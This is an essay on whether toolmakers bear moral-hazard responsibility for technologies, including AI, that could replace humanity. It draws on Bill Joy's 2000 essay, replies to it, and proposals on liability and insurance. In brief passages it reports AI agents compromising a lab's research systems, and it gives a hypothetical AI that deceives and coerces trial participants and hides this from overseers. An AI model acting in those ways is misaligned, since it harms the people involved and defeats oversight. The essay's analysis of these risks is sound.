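# Is it a moral hazard to make tools for a technology that could replace humanity?

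## Bill Joy's worry and the argument it contains

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices from single atoms and molecules) could lead to human extinction. He wrote that he felt "very uncomfortable" because he "may be working to create tools" with which others would build "the technology that may replace our species".

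The sentence raises a problem in the ethics of technology, and a few terms help to state it. A toolmaker is a scientist or engineer whose work helps others build a technology but who does not decide how they use it. An enabling tool is a method, program, machine or finding, supplied by a toolmaker, that makes a later technology possible, cheaper or sooner. Downstream use is what other people do with that tool. Human replacement means that machines or other successors take the place of the human species, through extinction, loss of control or a gradual handover. Economists speak of moral hazard when people take more risk because someone else bears the consequences. In everyday speech, the phrase covers any situation that tempts people to behave badly. Joy's discomfort partly fits both senses.

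### What Joy had built

Nothing Joy had made by 2000 was meant as artificial intelligence. He arrived at Berkeley as a graduate student in the mid-1970s and after a few years began distributing software he had written: a system for teaching the programming language Pascal, some utilities for the Unix operating system, and a text editor called vi, which people still used widely more than twenty years later. This work grew into Berkeley Unix, a version of Unix so popular that Joy never finished his doctorate. He took a job with DARPA, the US military's research agency, putting Berkeley Unix on the internet and making it reliable. He wrote of the Berkeley years, "frankly, I saw no robots here, or anywhere near." In the early 1980s he joined the other founders of Sun, where he helped design three microprocessor architectures and worked on the ideas that became Java, a programming language.

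Joy wrote the text editor vi, which makes him an awkward but useful case. A text editor helps anyone who writes code, including people trying to build a thinking machine, yet hardly anyone would call vi a step towards the end of humanity. If Joy had reason to worry, a large part of his profession did too.

### How he came to the worry

Joy dated his unease to a day in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in a hotel bar at a technology conference with the philosopher John Searle when Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for blind people, joined them and resumed an argument that he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil said that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him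 part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

The passage in it that troubled Joy most assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can, now usually called superintelligence. In the first of its two cases, people let the machines make their own decisions. The machines need not seize power, because people hand over more and more decisions to get better results. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. Readers learned only on turning the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy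 called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still saw "some merit in the reasoning".

Around the same time, Joy found an economic version of the story in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a co-founder of the large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. When the Isthmus of Panama joined the two Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec reasoned that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by driving the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could afford, though taxes and laws might delay this for a long time. Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss all this with his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

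Joy remained uneasy about the new technologies, mainly because of self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine that can copy itself might spread from one laboratory accident. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups and even individuals.

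Joy based his date on a forecast about computer hardware. He had expected Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, to meet physical limits in about 2010, so thinking machines had seemed remote to him. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of individual molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that the improvement could continue for another thirty years, and that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. (Twenty doublings make roughly a million, so this assumes one doubling every eighteen months.) He thought this was enough computing power for what Kurzweil and Moravec had described. An intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030, and from there he saw only "a small step" to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. The largest gap in the forecast was that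 he had no account of how computing power would turn into intelligence.

With four years to go, Joy looks roughly right about the timing but wrong about the route. Molecular circuits did not displace silicon, and there is no robot species. Learning from data closed the gap between computing power and ability, above all in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now use those systems to help build the next ones. In September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: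 The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main result, which is that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Its rival Anthropic published comparable figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though it did none of the measured work fully on its own. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities. Joy's small step has turned out to be a series of partial steps, and the labs have taken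 some of them.

### What he thought he owed

Joy proposed that humanity give up some lines of research, with scientists bound by an oath, but he drew a narrower conclusion about his own work. In 2000 he was working on making software more reliable, and he had always believed that reliable software made the world safer. If he came to believe the opposite, he wrote, he would be "morally obligated to stop this work". He could imagine that day coming, but he had not reached it and went on working. He also wrote that he felt a deeper personal responsibility than before for the work he might still do, though not for the work he had already done.

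Joy's distinction between his past and future work makes sense given what he knew at each point. He didn't think robots were near when he wrote vi as a young man, but by 2000, as a chief scientist, he had read Moravec and could no longer say they were far off.

His rule for stopping is shakier because it takes effect only once toolmakers believe that their work does more harm than good. They are poor judges of this, since their salary, their reputation and usually their love of the work give them reasons to believe otherwise. Joy had felt this pull himself. He described staying up all night at Berkeley, and moments he called ecstatic, when a program he had imagined seemed to be already in the machine and he only had to release it. He also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had felt the lure of nuclear weapons and blamed a "technical arrogance" that overtakes scientists when they see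 how much their cleverness can achieve.

### The argument, premise by premise

Joy did not set his reasoning out in steps, and the version below makes explicit some things that he only implied.

1. Human replacement would be a grave loss, or at least something that nobody has the right to impose on everyone else.
2. Some enabling tools make human replacement likelier, or bring it sooner.
3. The people who make those tools can foresee this.
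4. Other people's later choices do not release the makers from responsibility.
5. Nor does the fact that others would have made the same tools.
6. The makers gain from the work while other people carry most of the risk.

Therefore making such tools needs a justification, and most toolmakers have not given one.

The conclusion only puts the burden of proof on the person doing the work. A toolmaker may still have an excellent justification; Joy himself thought that genetic engineering might soon provide treatments for most diseases. He had little evidence beyond conversations for the claim that most toolmakers have not met that burden. People who knew about the dangers told him that this was nothing new, or that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things all day. He thought they were treating awareness of a problem as if it were a response to it.

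A reader can reject any one of the six premises and keep the others, and how the argument fails depends on which one they reject. Without the first or second, the toolmaker has nothing to justify. Without the third, there may still be a disaster, but the toolmaker is not to blame for it. Without the fourth or fifth, the toolmaker has an excuse.

Hillis, for example, would doubt the first premise. He had told Kurzweil that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but that he would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. For a person who feels that way, a gradual passage from flesh to machine may be no loss. The second half of the premise is harder to reject, because Hillis's willingness to take a silicon body gives him no standing to accept one for everybody else.

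The second premise is mostly a matter of fact, and whether it holds depends heavily on the tool. It would be hard to show that vi changed when any technology arrived. The case is stronger for AI research methods, and AI developers act as though they believe it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had wide access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". By giving this reason, Anthropic accepts that some of its findings would work as enabling tools for others. The redactions do not show whether faster AI development also makes human replacement more likely.

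Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, disputed the third premise. In excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been, on balance, good or bad for society. If people cannot settle that about an invention more than fifty years old, he thought, they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. This is a strong point against anyone who claims to know how an invention will turn out on balance, but a weaker one against Joy. He needed to foresee only that his tools might contribute to a catastrophe, just as an engineer can know that a dam might burst without knowing whether dams have been good for civilisation.

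Someone who denies the fourth premise holds that responsibility lies with whoever finally builds and releases the dangerous machine, since that person is a free adult who could have chosen otherwise. Joy disagreed. He wrote that as a "toolbuilder" he had to struggle with how people used his tools. He gave no argument for this, and many toolmakers would not accept it.

Joy's case is weakest at the fifth premise. In *Promise and Peril* (October 2000), Kurzweil replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of abandonment. If they are inevitable, one engineer's refusal changes only who does the work. Joy's own proposals are hard to reconcile on this point. He called for an agreement covering the whole species, which suggests that he did not expect one person's stopping to be enough. Yet he also resolved to stop alone if it came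 to that. This resolution makes sense only if stopping might change the outcome or matters even when it doesn't, and Joy did not say which he believed.

Toolmakers would die along with everyone else, which is an obvious objection to the sixth premise. But in 2000 a toolmaker's own life was one of roughly six billion at stake, while the salary and the credit went to the toolmaker alone. Joy touched on the economics in an endnote, where he cited a paper by David Forrest on regulating nanotechnology. Forrest considered strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they weren't careless. No developer could pay for a destroyed biosphere, so in theory nobody bound by such a rule should ever develop the technology. That left only government regulation, which Joy did not find reassuring.

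The argument would still hold without this last premise, though in a weaker form. An unpaid volunteer who foresaw that a tool might help end the human species would also owe an explanation. The premise adds a reason to doubt the explanations that paid toolmakers give themselves and others.

### Brown and Duguid's reply

The main early reply appeared on 13 April 2000, the same month as Joy's essay. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox and head of its Palo Alto research centre, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of "tunnel vision". They thought he saw the technology clearly but left out how society steers it through governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements. They expanded the argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001).

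Their best evidence is nuclear power. In 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light people's homes and run their cars. As late as 1974, Brown and Duguid noted, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100. The physics had not changed, but environmentalists, worried neighbours, regulators and competing energy producers had held the industry back. When they wrote, genetically modified crops were meeting similar resistance. The industry had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but it had since run into boycotts and legal challenges, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

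Brown and Duguid also thought that Joy treated enormous steps as small ones. They wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". In their view, robots could not learn in any significant way, and computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They reported that experts at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 collectively gave a rating of zero, on a scale from zero to five, to the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings.

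That part of the reply has not held up. The systems of 2026 learn well, and OpenAI now gives its agents research tasks that would take a skilled person days. The experts' zero is better evidence of how remote the prospect felt in 2000 than of how remote it was.

The social part of Brown and Duguid's argument has lasted better. It is a good answer to Joy's claim that the world was heading into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and it shows that his essay slides from what engineers could build to what would happen. A defence of the second premise has to allow for the chance that other people will intervene between the tool and the catastrophe. One of their cases also bears on the sixth premise. StarLink was a genetically modified corn that turned up where it should not have. Licensing it had earned its maker, Aventis CropScience, less than $1 million, and by their account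 dealing with the contamination was costing the firm hundreds of millions. So the makers of a risky product do sometimes bear its costs. But that can happen only if the courts, the customers and the firm itself survive the harm, which they would not if humanity were replaced.

It is less clear how well efforts to slow AI work. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after agents compromised its research systems in July 2026. In August it placed further restrictions on a model called Astra. Over the next week, the computing it used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but other models used about 85 per cent of what was freed, and the total barely changed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for developers to coordinate on a slower pace. Yet METR found in November that Anthropic was developing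 its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Nuclear power may also make the argument look stronger than it is, because a power station is large, expensive and visible to people nearby. Joy was thinking of the nuclear bomb, and efforts to control it internationally failed. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and by 1955 both sides had hydrogen bombs.

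Brown and Duguid give much less guidance on what a single toolmaker should do. They thought that refusal by individual conscientious scientists looked weak beside the threat Joy described, and that forecast is probably right, but it doesn't tell Joy whether to go on with his work. He also can't simply leave the matter to society, because toolmakers are part of the society they describe. Their own list of the forces that slowed nuclear power includes "concerned scientists". They also argued that alarming predictions can help prevent what they predict, as they believed those of Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had done. This works only if some people who understand the danger are worried enough to speak. They closed their first reply by saying that people should be grateful to Joy for warning of trouble ahead when so many of his colleagues insisted there was none.

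## Moral hazard: gaining from a risk that others carry

In economics, moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else would bear the loss. If a driver leaves a car on a dark street knowing the insurer would replace it, that is moral hazard only if the driver would have parked somewhere safer without the insurance.

### From fire insurance to Arrow and Pauly

Nineteenth-century insurers coined the phrase "moral hazard" and used it vaguely. *The Morals of Moral Hazard* (McCaffrey, 2016) traces "hazard" to games of chance and "moral" to two meanings that the insurers ran together. One was the ordinary sense of good and bad. The other came from the "moral scientists" of the time, who looked for regularities in human life and death and used the word for customary behaviour and for people's own estimates of risk. The stock example was fire insurance, where a policyholder might burn down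 a building to collect the money or merely take less care to prevent a fire. Insurers sometimes blamed the policyholder's character and sometimes the temptation the policy created, but seldom discussed both at once. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996), the standard history, concludes that moral hazard has "never been a straightforward, purely logical or scientific concept".

The question about toolmakers is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who asks whether Joy's work was a moral hazard could be asking about his character or his position, and a person of excellent character can be in a position to gain from a risk that others carry.

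In 1921 the Chicago economist Frank Knight applied the idea of moral hazard beyond insurance. According to McCaffrey, he saw it in any situation where one person bears the consequences of another's decisions. By this definition, a toolmaker can create a moral hazard without having an insurance policy. The rest of humanity bears the risk as an insurer would, but it hasn't agreed to do so and isn't paid for it.

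The modern debate began with Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care. According to Grignon, Hurley and colleagues in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Arrow borrowed the term from the insurance industry, where he had worked as a young man. He used it to mean that people with health insurance use more care for the same illness than people without it, which made full coverage hard to sell. In 1968 Mark Pauly objected to the term's moral overtones. Insurance lowers the price of a visit to the doctor, so people go more often, and everyone who holds the insurance shares the cost of the extra visits. Pauly saw this as "rational economic behavior" and not as wicked. Arrow replied that behaviour could be both rational and wicked, and that Judas Iscariot had no doubt "turned a tidy profit from one of his transactions".

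Arrow later used the broader term "hidden action" for anything one party does that affects the outcome and that the other party can't observe. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a frontier lab, and METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how much remains hidden even from an evaluator with wide access. An insurer who could see so little would struggle to set a premium.

### Externality, recklessness and temptation

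An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, and it can exist without anyone changing their behaviour. A factory owner who would run the plant the same way even if he had to pay for the smoke imposes an externality without moral hazard. Insurance can produce moral hazard without an externality, because the policyholder grows careless but the company that pays for the carelessness agreed to take on the risk and charged for it.

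Toolmakers impose an externality whenever their tools add to a risk that strangers carry. This is also a moral hazard only if they would take less risk when they had to cover the whole loss themselves. Someone who is certain that their tool is harmless would release it even then, so they are not a case of moral hazard, though the danger to everyone else is the same. The threat of having to pay for damage afterwards would not deter this person, because they expect none, so charging them in advance might be the only way to change their mind.

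A reckless person knows of a risk and disregards it. A climber who goes up alone without a rope may be reckless even though a fall would harm hardly anyone else. Moral hazard doesn't require a bad attitude, or even awareness. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) compares it to the way people hold a sturdy object less carefully than a fragile one. Insurance makes the world safer for policyholders, so they take less care.

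The appeal of an elegant technical problem is a moral hazard only in the loose, everyday sense, because it could be just as strong for a scientist who had to bear the consequences of every accident.

### Hale and Braynen on whether it is wrong

The philosopher Benjamin Hale sided with Pauly. His *Moral Hazards* (2005) described moral hazard as a market failure, associated mostly with insurance and by extension with many public policies. In *What's So Moral about the Moral Hazard?* (2009), which Braynen summarises, Hale considered whether deception, cheating or stealing might make moral hazard wrong in itself. He found that it need not involve any of them and concluded that it is morally neutral.

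Braynen accepts the finding but rejects the conclusion. He compares moral hazard to power, which falls between domination, which is bad by definition, and a chair, which raises no moral question. Power may or may not be legitimate, so there is always a question of whether it is. Braynen thinks the same is true of moral hazard because it moves costs from one person to another. If people are responsible for the consequences of what they do, then anyone whose costs fall on someone else needs a justification. He doesn't insist on that view of responsibility, but he says that people who hold it can't also call moral hazard neutral.

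The justification is often easy to find. An insurer that understood the risk and agreed to carry it has no grounds to complain. Extra risk-taking can even be good. Braynen imagines poor families who let their children play school sports only when they have medical insurance. The insurance leads to more injuries, but if every child is entitled to play, justice requires the insurance anyway.

Suppose an engineer publishes a method that halves the cost of training a large AI model. She describes it accurately, breaks no rules and takes nothing that belongs to anyone else, so she passes all of Hale's tests. Braynen would still ask what entitles her to add to other people's risk. She can't point to an agreement, because the roughly eight billion people who carry the risk haven't made one. She needs another justification, such as benefits to those same people, or a decision by a public body with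 the authority to accept the risk for them.

Braynen's argument is the stronger one here. Insurance looks innocent mostly because the people who carry the risk have consented to it, and in this case they have not. But his argument relies on the wrong of shifting harm onto others, which is just as objectionable when nobody's behaviour changes, so it would apply equally to the factory owner. Moral hazard adds a reason to distrust the toolmaker's own verdict, because people's willingness to go ahead is much weaker evidence that a risk is worth taking when they are risking other people's lives than when they are risking their own money.

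There is also a case for not holding toolmakers responsible for all the harm done with their tools. If Joy had been personally liable for everything anyone ever wrote with vi, he would have been foolish to distribute it. The parallel to the school-sports case is useful work that people will do only if they don't have to answer for every misuse.

Braynen adds a point about fairness. An insurer often can't tell careful customers from lucky ones, so the careful end up paying for the careless. Similarly, if two AI labs release models and neither causes a disaster, outsiders may not be able to tell which one took precautions. The careful lab then gets no credit for the delay it accepted.

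### What the maker pays and what everyone pays

The conflict between a toolmaker and everyone else comes down to two inequalities. Let *p* be the chance of extinction that a tool adds. A purely self-interested maker goes ahead if

private benefit > *p* × (own loss).

Everyone's interest, taken together, requires that

total benefit > *p* × (total loss).

Suppose, for illustration, that the tool adds one in a billion to the chance of extinction, and that each of 8.2 billion lives is worth $10 million. Economists infer such values from what people pay to avoid small dangers. Someone who will pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying implicitly values a life at $10 million. At that value, extinction would be a loss of $82 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-billion chance of it is an expected loss of $82 million. The maker's own share is a billionth of $10 million, or one cent.

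A maker who acts only on self-interest will therefore go ahead if they stand to earn $1 million from the tool. If nobody else benefits, everyone taken together is $81 million worse off in expectation. A larger risk increases both losses by the same proportion.

| Added chance of extinction | Expected loss to the maker | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $0.01 | $82 million |
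| 1 in a million | $10 | $82 billion |
| 1 in a thousand | $10,000 | $82 trillion |

Small risks also add up. If ten thousand makers each add a risk of one in a billion, together they add about one in a hundred thousand, for an expected loss of $820 billion. Each maker's decision adds one cent to their own expected loss.

The calculation so far counts only the maker's benefit, but useful tools also help other people. If the tool is worth two cents to the average person, the total benefit is about $164 million, twice the expected loss, and making it is in everyone's interest. The break-even point is about one cent per person, rising to $10 if the risk is one in a million. A good medical technology might well be worth that much, but a slightly better way of placing advertisements probably would not be.

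Self-interest can also stop people from making tools they ought to make. Suppose finishing a tool would cost someone $50,000 in lost earnings and bring the world $200 million in benefits. The maker's equal share of those benefits would be between two and three cents, so a selfish maker wouldn't finish it. The gap between the two inequalities shows that a maker's private decision is a poor guide to what is good for everyone, but not that people make too many tools.

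The calculation counts only people now alive. It also treats a dollar's gain to one person as making up for a dollar's loss to another, so "two cents each" might mean $164 million for a few thousand shareholders and nothing for anyone else. Its biggest weakness is that nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion chance of something that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about the size of the total risk. Only the maker's share of the loss doesn't depend on *p*. If everyone would lose equally, that share is about one part in eight billion.

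### The makers would die too

Someone might object that this isn't a moral hazard because toolmakers share the risk. An arsonist can collect the insurance and walk away, but in an extinction the toolmakers would die along with everyone else.

Research on health insurance lends this reply some support. Grignon and colleagues report that economists regard carelessness about one's own health as a fairly minor problem, because no policy covers the pain or the risk of dying. The evidence is thin but consistent with this view. Braynen cites an experiment by the research organisation RAND in which making people pay more of their own medical costs had no effect on their rates of smoking or obesity. Insurance seems to have little effect on how careful people are when they would still suffer the main harm themselves.

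But a patient suffers most of the harm of their illness, whereas a toolmaker who dies in an extinction suffers a tiny fraction of its harm. The one cent in the calculation already accounts for the maker's own death. Adding the deaths of ten relatives and friends, whose lives the maker values as much as their own, raises it to eleven cents.

Fear for one's own life does deter a maker when the risk is large. On the same figures, a maker with $1 million to gain would stop only when the added chance of extinction reached one in ten. The true threshold is surely lower, since most people wouldn't accept a one-in-ten chance of death for $1 million. Still, a selfish maker would accept risks from one in a billion to somewhere short of one in ten, which everyone else should refuse unless the benefits were huge.

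Above that range, the objection is right. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anyone who believes that has ample selfish reason to be afraid, so if they carry on, shifting risk onto others can't be the whole explanation. They may think their own work adds little to the total risk, or reduces it.

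### Why courts can't help afterwards

For ordinary harms, the law narrows the gap between who gains and who bears the risk by making the person who caused the harm pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats AI risk as a standard externality with the same remedy. The remedy fails when the defendant is "judgment-proof", meaning that the damage is greater than everything the defendant owns. Friedman observes that this is moral hazard, since the firm is liable only up to what it can pay and the victims bear the rest.

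Figures from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, show how this affects a firm's choices. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 per cent. The total expected costs, including the programme and the damage, are $2.01 billion, $1.05 billion and $400 million respectively, so the comprehensive programme is best for society. But the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion. If it has to pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful, its own expected costs are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so it chooses the basic programme.

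Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule works better in these conditions. Under such a rule, a developer that took reasonable care may owe nothing, so extra care gives it a chance of avoiding bankruptcy even when the possible damages far exceed its assets. This is a good argument, but it applies only to disasters after which courts still function.

Joy's endnote in *Wired* cited Forrest for the view that strict liability would in theory stop anyone from developing nanotechnology. In practice, the threat of owing $82 quadrillion deters a firm that can't pay it no more than the threat of ordinary bankruptcy. Joy nonetheless came to favor a market solution. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy suggests insurance as risk reduction mechanism for nanotechnology* quotes a later essay in which he wanted to "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business", with actuaries making the most dangerous work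 the most expensive.

Insurers would quickly run out of money to cover such a loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and calls existential risks "obviously (commercially) uninsurable". Trout thinks a judgment of that size might bankrupt some AI start-ups but not companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, whose market values are in the trillions of dollars. Yet even $4 trillion is less than 1/20,000 of the illustrative loss, and nobody would be alive to collect it after an extinction.

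### Paying before the catastrophe

Nobody can collect damages after the loss, so most proposed solutions try to charge for the risk beforehand, while the courts still work. The charge on the illustrative tool would be $82 million, which a large company can pay, although nobody can pay for the loss.

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe after a near miss, because they could never pay for the catastrophe itself. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so the developer must pay each victim a further $20 million in punitive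 damages.

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. This one would be 200 times larger. Weil thinks legislatures or state courts could change these rules. The method also depends on smaller failures happening before a catastrophe, which would be harder to change. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, nobody pays. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' guesses about a catastrophe that didn't happen would be erratic, and that a firm might decide its money was better spent on lawyers than on safety.

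Weil concedes the limit of liability that matters most for toolmakers. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, OpenAI speeds up to stay ahead of them, and an OpenAI system then causes harm. Weil says no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. Joy worried about this sort of chain, in which a tool makes a dangerous technology arrive sooner through the decisions of several other people. Many toolmakers could therefore pay nothing even if a liability system worked exactly as Weil hopes.

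Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability is fair even to the developers it reaches, because they would pay for all the harm while much of the benefit went to others. They might then hold back tools that are in everyone's interest. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly while still charging for the risks. This is right in principle, since it corrects developers' incentives on both benefits and risks. But the government would have to recognise the benefits and pay for them promptly, and the benefits of research are notoriously hard to predict.

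In the 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort. Developers would pay a compulsory fee each time they trained a model above a certain size, and the fee would depend on the estimated risk. Officials would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted, a method meant to encourage honesty. The fees would help fund safety research. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments, too, are judgment-proof against extinction. The scheme is therefore a tax on risk rather than insurance, which is fine if the aim is to change behaviour. But developers have a reason to understate the danger, and although Trout suggests ignoring each firm's answer when setting its own fee, an honest survey can still be wrong. The fee also falls only on companies that train large models,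 so the engineer who published the cheaper training method would not pay it.

Trout now favours compulsory private insurance for catastrophic risks, ideally through a single insurer owned jointly by the developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. Such an insurer could not cover extinction, but the hope is that the precautions it required against survivable catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for some dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but less plausible for a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

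Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier lab caused a catastrophe that it could not pay for, the other labs would cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness, judged by things like computing power and AI revenue. This would give each lab a reason to watch its rivals. Sharing liability might also make labs more careless, so Friedman suggests that the others pay only once the responsible firm has exhausted its own money. But the bankrupt lab's staff and technology might then end up with a less scrupulous owner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines this kind of shared liability with a jointly owned insurer and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. It notes that investors know far less than the labs about the risk they would be buying. These arrangements all increase the money available for compensation, but none would help if a catastrophe destroyed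 the firms and killed the investors.

The scheme that fits toolmakers best comes from a debate over virus research. In 2012 several research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or a terrorist would start a pandemic. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed pricing the risk, and *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) developed the idea. The expected harm would become part of the cost of a grant. The laboratory would either buy compulsory liability insurance or pay a charge set by a public body, which would estimate the risk and convert it into money using the value of a statistical life.

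Existing law failed on a much smaller scale in 2007, when poorly maintained drains at Pirbright in England caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Nobody could prove that a particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. An insurance rule would need to make someone liable even without proof of negligence. It would probably also need to cap that liability, because no insurer could cover the losses from a global pandemic. Other people would still bear any losses above the cap.

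The state-set charge avoids this problem because the laboratory pays before any harm occurs, so nobody has to trace the harm to its source. The charge covers misuse by strangers as well as accidents. It also takes account of benefits that spill over to others, because scientists still judge how valuable the research is but now compare that value with its full cost. In the running example, a funder would approve the grant only if it believed the tool was worth more than $82 million to the public.

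Farquhar and colleagues list several weaknesses, including that risky work might move to countries without a charge, politicians might pressure the assessors, and laboratories might hide accidents if reporting them raised the charge. They also think risks are much easier to estimate than benefits, since analysts can use records of past laboratory accidents and models of how diseases spread. No comparable record exists for human replacement by machines, so an assessor could defend a charge based on a one-in-a-billion chance or one based on a one-in-a-trillion chance, which would be a thousand times smaller.

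### The firm and the employee

All of these repairs act on institutions, but most toolmakers are employees. A court judgment might ruin a company and leave its engineers' past salaries untouched. Shares tie employees more closely to the firm's fortunes, but their value can rise without limit and can't fall below zero, and unvested shares make it expensive to leave. Status is even more lopsided, because a researcher whose name is on a famous method keeps the credit for life, while nobody in particular is blamed for a harm that thousands of people contributed to.

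Charging a firm for risk can still affect its employees through the firm's rules. A company that has to pay for risk will hire people to look for it and will sometimes listen to them. Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that careful testing may save the firm. Under strict liability, the lawyers lose that argument when the firm is near insolvency, and businesspeople and programmers make more of the decision.

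Trout now doubts that money for victims is the main issue. Earlier work by both Trout and Weil treated the judgment-proof problem as the industry's chief distortion, but Trout has since ranked it below the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and most people would probably agree. If that is right, moral hazard in the narrow financial sense explains only part of what the labs do.

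Pay can also affect people who care about everyone's interest and sincerely try to apply the second inequality. They have to choose a value for *p*, and they can't determine from observation whether it should be one in a billion or one in a trillion. At one in a billion, the expected loss is $82 million and building the tool needs a strong justification. At one in a trillion, the expected loss is $82,000 and a modest benefit is enough. An engineer whose salary, shares and friendships depend on going ahead has a reason to find the smaller number convincing, to read its critics less closely, and to stop checking it once it looks respectable. This can happen without anyone lying, and no accident will reveal the mistake until it is too late. In 2000, Joy listed "great financial rewards" among the forces driving technologists.

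This argument is based on incentives, not on a measured effect. Firms show something similar. Ramakrishnan argues that companies have reasons not to investigate the dangers of their own products, because whatever they find may frighten customers and later help someone sue them. Selection alone could produce the same pattern. If people estimate a danger independently and only those with low estimates take the job, the staff will be too optimistic on average, even though each of them reasoned honestly.

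Amodei's estimate counts against the simplest version of the theory, because a great deal of money has not led him to think the danger is negligible. Pay might instead influence how much good people expect their work to do, or how much safer they believe their own lab is than its rivals. Someone can easily hold either belief and still think the risk is frighteningly high.

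## Human replacement: whether it would be a loss

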